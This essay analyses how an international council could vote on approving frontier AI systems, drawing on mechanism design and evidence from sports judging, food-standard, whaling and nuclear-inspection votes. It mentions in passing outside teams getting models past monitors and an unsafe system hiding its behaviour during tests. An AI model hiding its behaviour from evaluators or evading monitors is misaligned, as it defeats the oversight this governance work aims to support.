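Forecasts about a refused system also can't be scored, because there is no outcome to compare them with. A state that wants refusal can therefore exaggerate the danger, win the vote and avoid being scored. "Decision Markets with Good Incentives" (Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that forecasts used to choose between options stay honest only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. A council would have to approve, at random, a few systems it believed were dangerous, and no government should agree to that. Scoring could also fail after an approval, because a worldwide loss of control might leave nobody to collect the fine.

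The council can still score smaller forecasts about existing models, because these resolve soon and don't depend on the vote. States could forecast how many of twenty planted faults another country's institute will find, or whether an outside team will get a model past its monitor within thirty days. An approved run would give states more to forecast as it grew. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders whenever effective compute (the size of a run, adjusted for better algorithms) rises by a set factor. According to her 2025 survey of company frameworks, OpenAI repeated its evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A tenfold scale-up would therefore trigger three rounds of evaluation under OpenAI's rule, but only one under Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

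Such scores would show which states forecast well, and the council could use them to set weights or to choose whose tests to fund. But a government that badly wanted approval could be honest about planted faults for years and then exaggerate in the one vote it cared about.

### Scoring states against one another

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method for questions whose answer nobody will ever learn. It pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. In a simple version, two states each receive a payment if their reports match. If a state in the nine-state council sees "looks safe", there is a 58% chance that any other given state saw the same (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If the other state is honest, an honest report therefore matches 58% of the time and a false one 42% of the time.

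The payment must again outweigh the stake. If a false report is worth $500 million, each match has to pay more than $3.1 billion. A worse problem is that if all nine states always say "looks safe", they match every time and earn more than honest states would. Even two such states can spoil the incentive. If two of the other eight always say "looks safe" and the council compares each state with another at random, a state with an unfavourable signal would match 43.5% of the time if it told the truth and 56.5% of the time if it lied.

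Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a partial remedy in 2013. Their method takes the rate at which two states' reports match on the same system and subtracts the rate at which they match on different systems. Two states that always say "looks safe" match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. If half of all systems are safe, an honest pair matches 58% of the time on the same system and 50% of the time on different ones, so it earns 0.08. But suppose the United States and China propose equally many systems, and two states approve every American one and reject every Chinese one. Their reports would always match on the same system and match half the time on different ones. They would earn 0.5, about six times as much as the honest pair, without testing anything.

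Dražen Prelec's "A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data" (2004) proposes a method that asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The method assumes that people take their own view as evidence of what others think. In a large council, states that saw "looks safe" would expect 58% of the others to agree, and states that saw "looks unsafe" would expect only 42% to say "looks safe". If the system is safe, 70% say so, but the average prediction is 53%. "Looks safe" is then more common than predicted, so the states that reported it get a larger reward. Prelec's proof needs a large group, but Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version in 2012 that works for yes-or-no questions with as few as three respondents.

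This method also fails if all the states share a blind spot. If an unsafe system hides its behaviour and nobody allows for that, 90% of states may see "looks safe" when they predicted, on average, that 56% would. They have all reported honestly, which is the method's aim, but the council would pay them more for this mistake than for being right about a safe system.

Rewards for agreement can also change how people judge. The best evidence comes from sport, where national officials have long scored their own countries' athletes in public. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 works on the subject. One of them, by Lee (2008), found that figure-skating judges who had given an extreme score moved closer to their colleagues in later scoring, apparently to protect their careers. Braeunig also warns that strict monitoring may lead judges to copy one another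 to avoid penalties. An institute that alone noticed a fault would face the same pressure if the council rewarded it for matching the others.

The decision itself, rather than a payment, can also give voters reason to report truthfully. Han and colleagues describe a voting mechanism based on this incentive, which two of them, Schoenebeck and Tao, designed in 2021. It reaches the outcome that the majority would want if it knew the fact. The design allows for differing preferences but assumes that voters share some aim, so it suits the leader and the follower better than two rivals with opposite aims.

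### Limiting what one report can do

If the council can't penalize exaggeration, it can try to keep it from affecting the result. Suppose nine states report these risks for a system: 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 6%. The mean is 2.0% and the median is 1.2%. If the most worried state reports 60% instead of 6%, the mean rises to 8.0% but the median stays at 1.2%.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that using the median gives voters no reason to misreport if each wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to their own. A state whose estimate is below the median can change the result only by reporting a figure above the median, which moves the result further from its estimate. The reverse holds for a state above the median. Moulin also showed that adding fixed, invented reports to the real ones still gives voters no reason to misreport. Six fixed reports of 100%, for example,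 would make the council adopt the eighth-lowest real estimate, here 4%. A council that requires eight votes could use this version.

The guarantee fails when states care about whether the system passes rather than about the risk estimate itself. If the risk limit is 1%, the state whose estimate is 1.2% can report 0.9% to get the system passed, because its report becomes the median. Using the median restricts how far one state can move the group's estimate, but a small change is enough to alter the decision when that estimate is close to the risk limit. Three partisan states that report zero risk have the same effect as three that always vote yes.

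Sports federations use a milder version of the median when they drop the highest and lowest scores. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that ski jumping and especially figure skating drop too many scores, which discards information and may make vote trading easier. The median of nine reports discards even more information because it ignores the size of every estimate except the middle one, and any five states acting together can control it.

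Another approach limits how often a state can make the same claim. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, in "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions" (2007), considered people who face many similar decisions at once. Under their scheme, each person must claim to feel strongly for or against a proposal about as often as such feelings are expected to occur. Nobody can then claim that every case is exceptional, so each person does best to save strong claims for the cases that matter most to them. As the number of decisions grows, the group comes close to the best outcome available to it.

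Suppose the nine-state council expects half of all proposed systems to be safe and lets each state vote yes on exactly five of the next ten. Three partisans for approval can then no longer vote yes on every system. If they spread their yes votes at random and the other six states vote honestly, the false approval rate under simple majority falls from 58% to about 20%, and the council is right 80% of the time instead of 70%.

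Some partisans might use their votes well. A state that gains 10 from a safe system and 2 from an unsafe one wants every system approved, but it wants the safe ones most, so it has a reason to vote yes on the systems that did well in its tests. A state that gains the same whether or not a system is safe has no such reason. It will save its yes votes for the systems that bring its own companies the most business, and the council will learn about its commercial interests rather than about safety. Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem covers preferences that only their holder knows, so it doesn't guarantee a better result.

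A ration also forces honest states to misreport. An honest state will see exactly five "looks safe" results in ten only a quarter of the time, and on average it would have to cast 12% of its votes against its evidence. Over a hundred votes the average falls to 4%, but a council that votes twice a year would take fifty years to hold that many. The share of safe systems could change completely in that time. If one faulty training method spread through the industry, the rule would still require every state to call half of the resulting systems safe.

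A ceiling on yes votes would be less dangerous than a quota, because no state would have to approve a system it distrusted. The council could also limit each state's vetoes, perhaps to two for every ten votes, so that a state inclined to refuse would have to choose which systems to block. But a state that had used both vetoes might then find a third system that deserved one.

### Sharing the gains and paying the losers

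Compensation changes what each state stands to gain or lose. In the earlier example, every state lost 90 from an unsafe system, while the leader gained 10 from a safe one and each of the eight followers gained 1. The leader therefore wanted approval after six favourable signals, and the followers only after eight. If the nine states pooled their total gain of 18 and took 2 each, every state's threshold would be 90/92, or 97.8%, and all would want approval after seven. No state would then have a reason to distort its report, and by Coughlan's argument they could talk candidly before voting.

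The leader would have to give up 80% of its gain. The council could get the same result by having the followers compensate the leader for refusals. If each follower paid the leader 0.98 whenever the council refused a system, the leader would receive 7.8 in total. Refusal would then hurt the leader less, so its threshold would rise from 90% to 97.8%. The followers' thresholds would fall to the same figure because they would have to pay for each refusal. But a developer's country could then make money by proposing systems that were sure to be refused, so the council would need to charge for applications or limit their number.

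Compensation can also turn a partisan into a state that responds to evidence. The rival that loses 5 from a safe system has no reason to approve anything. If it received 6 whenever an approved system proved safe, its net gain would be 1 and its threshold would match a follower's. The payment depends on the outcome rather than on how the rival votes, so the rival can still vote according to its evidence. However, the winners must gain enough to pay, and export licences may not make up for lost military standing.

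Forethought proposes a package for countries that stay outside its project and agree to stop training frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10% of equity reserved for them. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, the equal half would give each about 0.03%. Countries that kept training their own frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. The board would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment, so most countries that accepted the package would own a small share of the project without a seat.

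A promise of future benefits depends on the leader's willingness to keep it after building the system. Forethought's proposal would give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically feasible, so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. MacAskill proposes these measures in case the United States seizes control after creating AGI, but they would also make it harder for the United States to stop sharing the proceeds.

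Equity has a drawback as a way to encourage caution. It pays out when the project does well commercially, so it raises a country's gain from approval and lowers its threshold for approving. That is reasonable for a country that refused only because it gained nothing. But a country that was already inclined to approve would become less careful, and the shares would not make its estimate more accurate.

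### Who should cast the votes

If the council can't change what a government stands to gain or lose from the vote, it can give the vote to someone who doesn't share that government's interests. Government delegates are useful because they can commit their countries to respect the result and know which results their governments would defy, but they also take instructions from those governments. The obvious alternative is a panel of independent experts with fixed terms, like the civilian board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an American project.

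Sport offers a comparison of ways to appoint such people. In both ski jumping and figure skating, judges give higher scores to athletes from their own countries. But Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, found that the method of choosing Olympic judges makes a large difference. Ski jumping's international federation chooses them centrally and picks the least biased, while figure skating's national federations pick the most biased. Skating judges are even more nationalistic in minor contests than at the Olympics, and Zitzewitz suggests that pressure from their federations may make them more biased than they would like to be.

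Experts whom governments nominate might therefore behave much like delegates. A single fixed term removes the hope of reappointment, but most experts will still want jobs at home afterwards. Central appointment is a better protection if the states can agree on who appoints the experts, but that choice is also politically contested.

The ski-jumping results also suggest a problem with scored forecasts. Zitzewitz found that these judges show less nationalism in lower-level competitions, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics. Braeunig describes research by Heiniger and Mercier that found more bias in gymnastics judging in finals and among the top eight competitors. If experts know that the council uses their forecasts in small cases to decide who will judge the large ones, a clean record in the small cases may partly reflect their wish to be chosen.

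Not all national bias is deliberate. According to Braeunig, judges train with athletes and coaches from their own countries and may come to share those colleagues' idea of a good performance. One study of ski jumping found no increase in bias at critical jumps and concluded that the bias there was probably unintentional. Across sports, estimates of the bias range from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of the scores for a single performance, though some judges show hardly any and a few mark their compatriots down. Similarly, an AI expert who had spent a career working with one company's methods might trust a safety case built on them without any loyalty to the company's government.

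A simpler option is recusal, where the state whose developer has applied doesn't vote. Suppose this state would always vote yes and the other eight are honest. Under simple majority, the council approves 19% of unsafe systems and refuses 6% of safe ones. If the applicant's state sits out and approval still takes five votes, the council approves 6% of unsafe systems and refuses 19% of safe ones. Overall accuracy stays at 87%, so recusal has the same effect here as raising the requirement by one vote. That is worthwhile if false approvals are worse than false refusals. If the state would have voted honestly, however, the council loses a useful vote, possibly from the member that knows the system best. The council could still let that state present evidence.

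Acrobatic gymnastics already bars judges from scoring their compatriots in finals, Braeunig reports, but in many other competitions too many nations take part for such a rule to work. On an AI council, the problem would be that very few countries have leading developers, so the United States and China, whose cooperation matters most, would have to recuse themselves repeatedly. In MIRI's two-member council, recusal would leave each country as the sole judge of the other's systems.

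Recusal does nothing about rival states that want a refusal. In sport, bias against rivals seems to be a smaller problem than favouritism toward compatriots. Only one of six studies found solid evidence that judges mark down their compatriots' competitors, and the effect was tiny. But governments could easily behave worse than sports judges, who don't fear for their country's security when a foreign athlete wins.

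The most radical option takes the vote away from states. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which all the hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each settles for a hare if they stop trusting the others. On this view, countries that race would rather slow down together but need assurance that the others will, so they aren't partisans.

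They argue that assurance takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which helps with verification. But evaluators whom the companies engage and who use the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. If a more credible witness convinced governments that their rivals had stopped, a refusal would prevent more harm, and even the leading country would become more cautious.

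Citizens chosen by lot don't have to earn reappointment, and few have a large financial stake in a chip company, but they lack expertise. If their errors were independent, ninety-nine citizens who each had a 55% chance of being right would reach the right answer by majority vote 84% of the time, about as often as five of the invented states. But their errors wouldn't be independent, because they would all hear the same witnesses, as jurors do.

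An assembly is therefore better suited to choosing the risk limit than to estimating the risk. Two proposals from August 2026 give citizens tasks that don't require them to know whether a monitoring system works. In an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes a worldwide consultation in which AI models first interview people, people then deliberate online, and local and national assemblies finally feed into a global one. It would ask what people want AI to do and what it should never be allowed to do. The result would have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, suggests that an assembly could set the bounds for officials before an emergency and later review whether institutions acted legitimately.

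Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. If such models summarised the public's wishes in the first stage of her plan, the risk limit might reflect the values of the companies that trained them. The later stages are meant to correct this, but they could take years.

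### Secret or public ballots

A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy. In the scheme Dal Bó described, the leader promises a large payment to any follower whose yes vote proves pivotal. If the council publishes only the totals, the leader can't tell which four followers it owes after a 5–4 result, and a follower that voted no can claim the money too. Secrecy can't protect anyone after a unanimous vote, because the total reveals how each state voted.

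After a vote-trading scandal in figure skating at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score. It argued that vote-trading deals would lose their value because judges could now break them secretly. But Zitzewitz found that national bias then grew by about 20%, apparently because the loss of outside monitoring outweighed any reduction in vote trading. The union also enlarged the panels and made the scoring system more objective, so anonymity may not account for the whole change.

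The evidence on publishing scores is mixed. Braeunig reports that in ski jumping, disclosure seems to reduce both favouritism towards compatriots and the tendency of other judges to go along with it. A 2024 study by Fang and Ho found no such effect in figure skating, but it didn't account for some judges being more lenient with everyone.

The two sports also differ in how colleagues respond to a biased judge. A ski jumper with a compatriot on the panel gets a higher score from that judge, but the other four each lower theirs slightly, and the advantage disappears. A figure skater with a compatriot on the panel gets higher scores from the other judges too. They account for most of the advantage, which Zitzewitz takes as evidence of vote trading. Skaters even benefit from compatriots who judge different events. Governments can trade votes on far more issues, so a council shouldn't count on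 its members to offset a colleague's bias as ski-jumping judges do.

The effect of a secret ballot depends on who votes. A government delegate votes on instructions, and his government will probably find out whether he followed them, so secrecy protects him only from other governments. That could matter a great deal to a small state that buys its chips from the leading state. Secrecy could also protect an independent expert from her own government, which may be the one pressuring her. But outside scientists can challenge her reasons only if they know what she said, and a council can score her forecasts only if somebody keeps a record of them.

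A secretariat could keep the names secret and do the scoring, but everyone would then have to trust it, and skating's example is discouraging here too. According to Zitzewitz, the skating union altered online score sheets from earlier competitions so that they no longer showed which judge had given which score. It also began dropping three of the twelve judges' scores at random, which in effect added a random number to the average. When the statistician Jay Emerson noticed that this had once changed who won a medal, the union scrambled the order of the scores, which made such cases harder to find.

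Delayed publication is probably the best compromise. The council could seal every estimate before members see one another's, announce the result, and publish the names and reasons a year later, when the period covered by the ballot question has ended. A government could still buy votes and pay after publication, but its partners would have to trust a promise that a new minister might not keep. Some technical staff need anonymity more than the voters do, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel through which a project's staff can raise safety concerns anonymously, with a representative to argue their case. A national institute could use the same arrangement if its delegate ignored its findings.

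The table shows whether each tool addresses each of four failures. Several do nothing about shared mistakes, because even honest states can't report evidence that none of them has.

| Tool | Exaggerated estimates | Partisan states | Shared mistakes | Bought or traded votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts | Helps with small, checkable questions | Too weak against a large stake | Reveals some when forecasts fail | No effect |
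| Peer prediction and truth serum | Helps if nearly all the others are honest | Too weak against a large stake | Can reward them | Can reward blocs |
| Median of estimates | Limits their size, but not near the risk limit | Each still has a full vote | No effect | Any five states control the result |
| Rationed votes | Helps over many decisions | Forces them to choose | No effect | States may trade their rations |
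| Sharing gains | Removes much of the motive | Can make them respond to evidence | No effect | Replaces some private deals |
| Centrally appointed experts | Helps, though some bias remains | Removes government instructions | Helps only if their training differs | Helps if they don't depend on governments |
| Recusal | Removes the applicant's | Removes the applicant's vote, but not a rival's | No effect | Allies can still trade |
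| Citizens' assembly that sets the risk limit | No effect | Stops them bargaining over the limit | No effect | No effect on votes about the estimate |
| Secret ballot | Hides them | Hides them | No effect | Makes deals hard to enforce |
| Public ballot | Exposes them to challenge | Makes them easier to identify | Helps outsiders find them | Lets buyers check, but also critics |

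## Telling assessment from interest in the voting record

Once a council publishes its votes, even a year late, outsiders can try to work out whether its members are assessing systems or bargaining over them. One vote isn't enough to tell, because either could produce a 5–4 result. A series of votes might be enough if the evidence and the stakes vary between votes and somebody has recorded both.

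### What to look for

The first test is whether a state's votes change when the evidence does. If an outside team gets a system past its monitor a week before the vote, honest states should become less willing to approve the system, and those closest to their thresholds should switch first. A state that doesn't switch may have ignored the finding, or it may have been too far from its threshold for the finding to change its vote. If no finding ever changes a state's vote, the council can treat that state as a partisan, whatever its reasons. Applying this test also requires a measure of the evidence that doesn't come from the votes, such as an independent evaluator's published report.

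The next step is to compare states that had the same evidence but different ties to the developer's country. If its allies vote yes and its rivals vote no, that suggests interest, though allies often share advisers and may be making the same honest mistakes. Votes on other countries' systems help to distinguish the two explanations. States that share advisers should agree about everyone's systems, while states that favour a partner will be lenient with its systems and strict with its rival's.

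Honest dissenters can be wrong most of the time. In the nine-state council, the three states that vote no in an honest 6–3 approval will be right only 7% of the time. A better check than the dissenters' record is whether failures become more common as the number of no votes grows. If the votes are honest and independent, 30% of the systems approved by 5–4 will be unsafe, compared with 7% of those approved by 6–3 and 1.4% by 7–2. If states are only bargaining, the failure rate won't depend on the margin. The check covers only approved systems, and it loses power as the required majority rises, because a council that needs eight votes should have very few failures to compare.

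The most revealing votes to compare are those where a state's stake changed but the evidence didn't. Suppose a state votes against two systems from one developer, signs a contract to supply that developer with chips, and then votes for a third system with similar test results. The contract probably explains the switch, but the state need not have lied about the risk. It now gains more from approval, so it will accept a lower chance of safety. An honest estimate of a 95% chance of safety could justify a no before the contract and a yes after it. A ballot that asks for a probability removes this ambiguity, because a new contract is no reason to change an estimate of the risk.

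### Separating bias from the quality of information

A state that often votes no may be hard to convince, or it may be bad at reading evidence. Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, developed a way to separate the two and applied it to US Supreme Court votes from 1953 to 2008. In their model, a justice uses a private signal and a threshold to judge whether the law favours the plaintiff, much as a state judges whether a system is safe. The threshold measures her bias, and the accuracy of her signal is her precision.

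For a council, the method would have two steps.

1. Estimate how often each state votes yes on safe systems and how often on unsafe ones. The observer doesn't know which systems are which, but the voting patterns provide clues. If states respond to a common fact, they will tend to vote yes together on some systems and no together on others. The method finds the share of safe systems and the voting rates that make the observed patterns most likely.
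2. Turn each state's two rates into a precision and a threshold. The precision is a simple difference:

> precision = z(yes rate on safe systems) − z(yes rate on unsafe systems)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Three invented states show how this works.

| | Yes votes on safe systems | Yes votes on unsafe systems | Precision | Leans towards |
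|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | Approval |
| State B | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | Refusal |
| State C | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | Neither |

A and B will often disagree, but their information is equally good. C favours neither side and knows much less.

Iaryczower and Shum estimated that information about the case led justices to vote against their initial leaning about 44% of the time. The figure was 38% for cases about basic rights and 48% for economic cases, as one would expect if ideology matters more in rights cases.

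They also checked whether the justices had pooled their evidence before voting. If the justices had done so, any two of them could disagree only because their thresholds differed, so whenever they disagreed in similar cases, the same justice would side with the plaintiff. In 41 similar basic-rights cases from 1994 to 2004, 68 of 72 pairs of justices broke this pattern, counting each pair in both directions. An observer could apply the same check to a council's votes on similar systems from one developer. If state A is sometimes more favourable than state B and sometimes less, a fixed difference in their interests can't explain all their disagreements.

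*Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) applies the same approach to the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. The committee publishes each member's vote, and at least one member dissented in 64% of its 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. Five of its nine members are Bank executives, and the government appoints the other four from outside. Twenty-seven people served in that period, and each cast too few votes to be analysed separately, so the paper compares the executives with the outside members. It uses a Reuters survey of market economists, taken just before each meeting, to account for what everybody already knew.

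The executives' information was more precise than the outsiders', at about 2.6 compared with 1.9. In the most uncertain times, a single executive would choose the right rate about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an executive with no private information. This committee's votes therefore provided a good deal of evidence about the right rate, at least if the model identifies that rate correctly.

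The estimates of bias are much less secure, because they depend on how members are assumed to have voted. If members voted sincerely, the executives treated a rate that was too low as nearly twice as bad as one that was too high, and the outsiders did the reverse. If they voted strategically, the two groups' preferences were almost identical. Hansen and colleagues found that the model assuming sincere voting predicted votes better, but only by about one to three percentage points. The estimates of precision are the same under both assumptions. An observer of a council could therefore say more confidently which states had good information than which were biased.

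Even a reliable estimate of bias wouldn't reveal its source. A central banker whose model of the economy usually implies higher rates votes the same way as one who particularly dislikes inflation. Similarly, a state that honestly believes current alignment methods are weak may have the same voting record as a rival that wants to hold the developer back.

The method could give badly wrong results for governments, because it treats whatever makes votes move together as the fact being judged. Suppose half the proposed systems are American and half Chinese, and all nine states approve every system from one country and reject every system from the other. An observer using the method would conclude that every state could identify safe systems almost without error. The observer could prevent this by analysing each country's systems separately, just as Iaryczower and Shum take into account whether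 the government is a party to a case. The votes on each country's systems would not vary, so the observer would correctly draw no conclusion about the states' ability to identify safe systems.

Their estimates also depend on which cases reach the court, and the model can't fully separate this from what justices believed beforehand. The entry *The Value of Information in the Court* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a 2015 reanalysis that reproduced the calculations but challenged their robustness.

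### Why ten votes would reveal little

A council would produce far fewer votes than the Supreme Court and the Bank of England provided. If it voted twice a year, it would produce ten voting patterns in five years. Nine members can split in 512 ways, and the simplest version of the court model has 19 quantities to estimate.

Even the simplest check would usually fail with so few votes. Suppose an observer wants to know whether one state's votes follow the published evidence, which is favourable for five systems and unfavourable for the other five. If the state votes yes 70% of the time when the evidence is favourable and 30% of the time when it is unfavourable, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level) would detect the relationship only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 45 votes, or more than twenty years of voting. By then the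 state would have changed governments several times and might have changed its threshold too.

Combining the nine states' votes would help only to the extent that their errors were independent. Developers would also make the record less informative by applying only when they expected approval. If strong evidence supported nearly every proposal, honest states and partisans for approval would both vote yes almost every time. A partisan for refusal would stand out more, though a very cautious state could be mistaken for one.

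Probability estimates and scored tests with planted faults would add evidence when the voting record is short. But a government may behave differently when little is at stake, so the votes that older international bodies took on matters their members cared about are still worth examining.

### Meat and modified crops

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards for the UN's food and health agencies and adopts most of them by consensus. In July 2012 it voted on limits for residues of ractopamine in meat. Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. An independent expert committee had evaluated the drug several times and found that residues at the proposed limits would not affect human health. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), delegates exchanged views without changing their positions. They then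 voted 92–41 for a secret ballot, 68–64 to go ahead with the decision and 69–67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* adds that seven states abstained.

Each side had a commercial reason for its reading of the science. Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* reports that meat exporters wanted a standard to help them challenge import bans at the World Trade Organization. The American delegation described the opposition as mainly non-scientific. But the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cited the EU's food safety authority, which had found too little data to set a limit, so two expert bodies disagreed. However, the EU's position was older than that dispute. It had banned growth promoters since 1996, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine*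 (2012), which also lists China, India and Russia among the opponents.

This vote was in some ways close to an adequacy vote. States decided by majority whether a product met a safety standard, after experts had reported and with a lot of trade at stake. But the possible harm was far smaller, and a country that lost could keep its ban and defend it in a trade dispute. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can check which states voted with their trading partners.

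The EU's votes on genetically modified crops left a much better record. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) collects the results from 2003 to 2015. In every case, the European Food Safety Authority had already given a favourable opinion. National experts then voted in a standing committee, and if they reached no decision, the question went to a higher body of member states. Approval required a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes. The states reached that majority in one of 61 committee ballots and in none of the 57 ballots at the higher level.

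At the higher level, the Netherlands supported every application and Austria opposed every one. Smart and colleagues tested what best predicted a yes vote there. A model using only the country's identity scored 0.44 on a measure of fit where higher is better. Adding the type of crop, its new trait, its intended use, where the developer was based and the year raised the score only to 0.47, so the country's identity was far more useful for predicting votes than these details.

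Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, looked for national interests behind votes of this kind. According to Smart and colleagues, their earlier work linked the votes to public fear of genetically modified organisms, the importance of farming to a country's employment, the size of its organic sector and the voting minister's party.

These votes were clearly not assessments of individual crops, but they don't prove that governments would ignore a warning. The authority's opinion was favourable every time, so the record can't show how states would have voted after an unfavourable one. EU law also separates the authority's risk assessment from the states' decision about what to do, and it lets governments consider their voters' wishes when making that decision.

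Such votes carried little risk because the European Commission could authorise a crop itself when the states failed to agree. A minister could please voters at home by opposing a crop and still expect the country's farmers to be able to import it as feed. The pattern continued in later ballots. DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* describes one on growing modified maize in which more countries voted against than in favour, and the Commission counted the result as "no opinion". An adequacy vote would encourage the same behaviour if training could go ahead after a deadlock. If training stayed forbidden instead, a government that wanted the system would have to vote for it openly.

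### Whales and foreign aid

The International Whaling Commission provides the best evidence on what happens when votes and payments change together. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, studied the commission's 163 proposals from 1991 to 2006. Japan led the countries that favoured commercial whaling, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed it. These four rarely changed sides. The UK voted with Japan on only four proposals, and the US did so on only two. The four countries' positions therefore give a fixed standard for classifying the other members.

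Countries that received aid did change sides, and several joined the commission with no obvious interest in whales. Mongolia and Mali, both landlocked, voted with Japan. Dippel compared the aid each country received from each donor before and after the country joined Japan's side. Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person in the first year after the switch and another $9 in the second, then stayed at the higher level. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by about $15 per person in the first year and about $3 more in the second.

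The Japanese increase looks like a reward because it came only after the switch. The fall in the other donors' aid is harder to interpret because it began before countries switched. Perhaps countries that were losing Western aid went looking for a new donor. Dippel doesn't have a random change in votes or aid to rule out other causes, but a general change in a country's need for aid is an unlikely explanation, because aid from the two sides moved in opposite directions.

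Scientific advice had little influence on the main dispute in the whaling commission. In 1993 the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned after governments declined to adopt the method the committee had unanimously recommended for setting safe catch limits. Many of them objected to killing whales at all, so a finding that a catch was sustainable did not address their objection. The commission is therefore a poor guide to how states judge risk, but its membership rules are a useful warning. Any country can join for a modest fee and get a full vote, and an AI council with the same rules would let a leading state recruit supporters that had never tested an AI system. The whaling votes were also public, so donors could see how the countries they funded had voted. Japan proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006.

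### Findings by nuclear inspectors

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more in common with a council on AI than any of the other bodies does. Inspectors report their findings at nuclear sites, and the board's 35 member governments decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The facts are technical, some of the evidence is secret, and a mistake in either direction could affect everyone's security. The table shows the results of some of the board's main contested votes.

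| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |

The Board found non-compliance each time, so the inspectors' reports clearly mattered, and in that sense it did better than the EU's states did on crops. But the timing of the 2005 finding suggests that governments were also bargaining. The finding rested on breaches that the agency had described in a November 2003 report. The Board criticised Iran for them at the time but made no formal finding, while France, Germany and the UK negotiated a suspension of Iran's uranium enrichment. It made the finding only after Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005, which changed what governments wanted to do about the old breaches but not the evidence for them.

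The Board has also treated similar conduct differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea's cooperation and the tiny quantities involved may justify a milder response, but they don't change whether it had broken its agreement. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, criticised this inconsistency in "Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance" (2009).

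India's vote against Iran in 2005 came two months after the United States had offered it a civil nuclear deal. Before the Board voted again in February 2006, the American ambassador said publicly that the deal would probably die in Congress if India didn't vote against Iran, and India voted against Iran again. It may have done so anyway, since it had its own reasons to worry about an Iranian bomb. The American offer and the evidence both favored a vote against Iran, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Single votes and single switches usually present this difficulty.

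Dissenters are just as hard to judge. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, which confirmed the majority's 1993 suspicions. But China, which had voted no, had argued mainly for dialogue instead of referral to the Security Council. When a resolution combines a finding with a response, a state that accepts only the finding must vote against both or abstain. An AI council could avoid this by voting on the estimate separately, as in the rewritten ballot.

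### Judges with a nationality

International courts replace delegates with individuals who promise to be impartial. In "Is the International Court of Justice Biased?" (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that the court's judges voted for their own countries about 90% of the time. When their countries weren't involved, judges tended to favour states with a level of wealth similar to their own country's and, less clearly, a similar political system. Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no evidence that military alliances influenced the votes, which would be hard to explain if the judges were simply following their governments' instructions.

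Erik Voeten reached a more favourable conclusion in "The Impartiality of International Judges" (2008), which examined dissents at the European Court of Human Rights. He found no evidence that judges favoured their countries' allies or cultural neighbours. He did, however, find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments, much as sports judges do when national federations control their appointments.

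Judges interpret law, and often no later event shows which side of a disagreement was right, so their voting records can't show how accurately appointed experts would estimate a technical risk. The records are more useful as evidence about loyalty. An expert panel would probably be least reliable when a member's own country had applied, though more secure terms of office might reduce the problem. In other cases, similar backgrounds may influence votes more than alliances do.

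### Why governments listened about ozone

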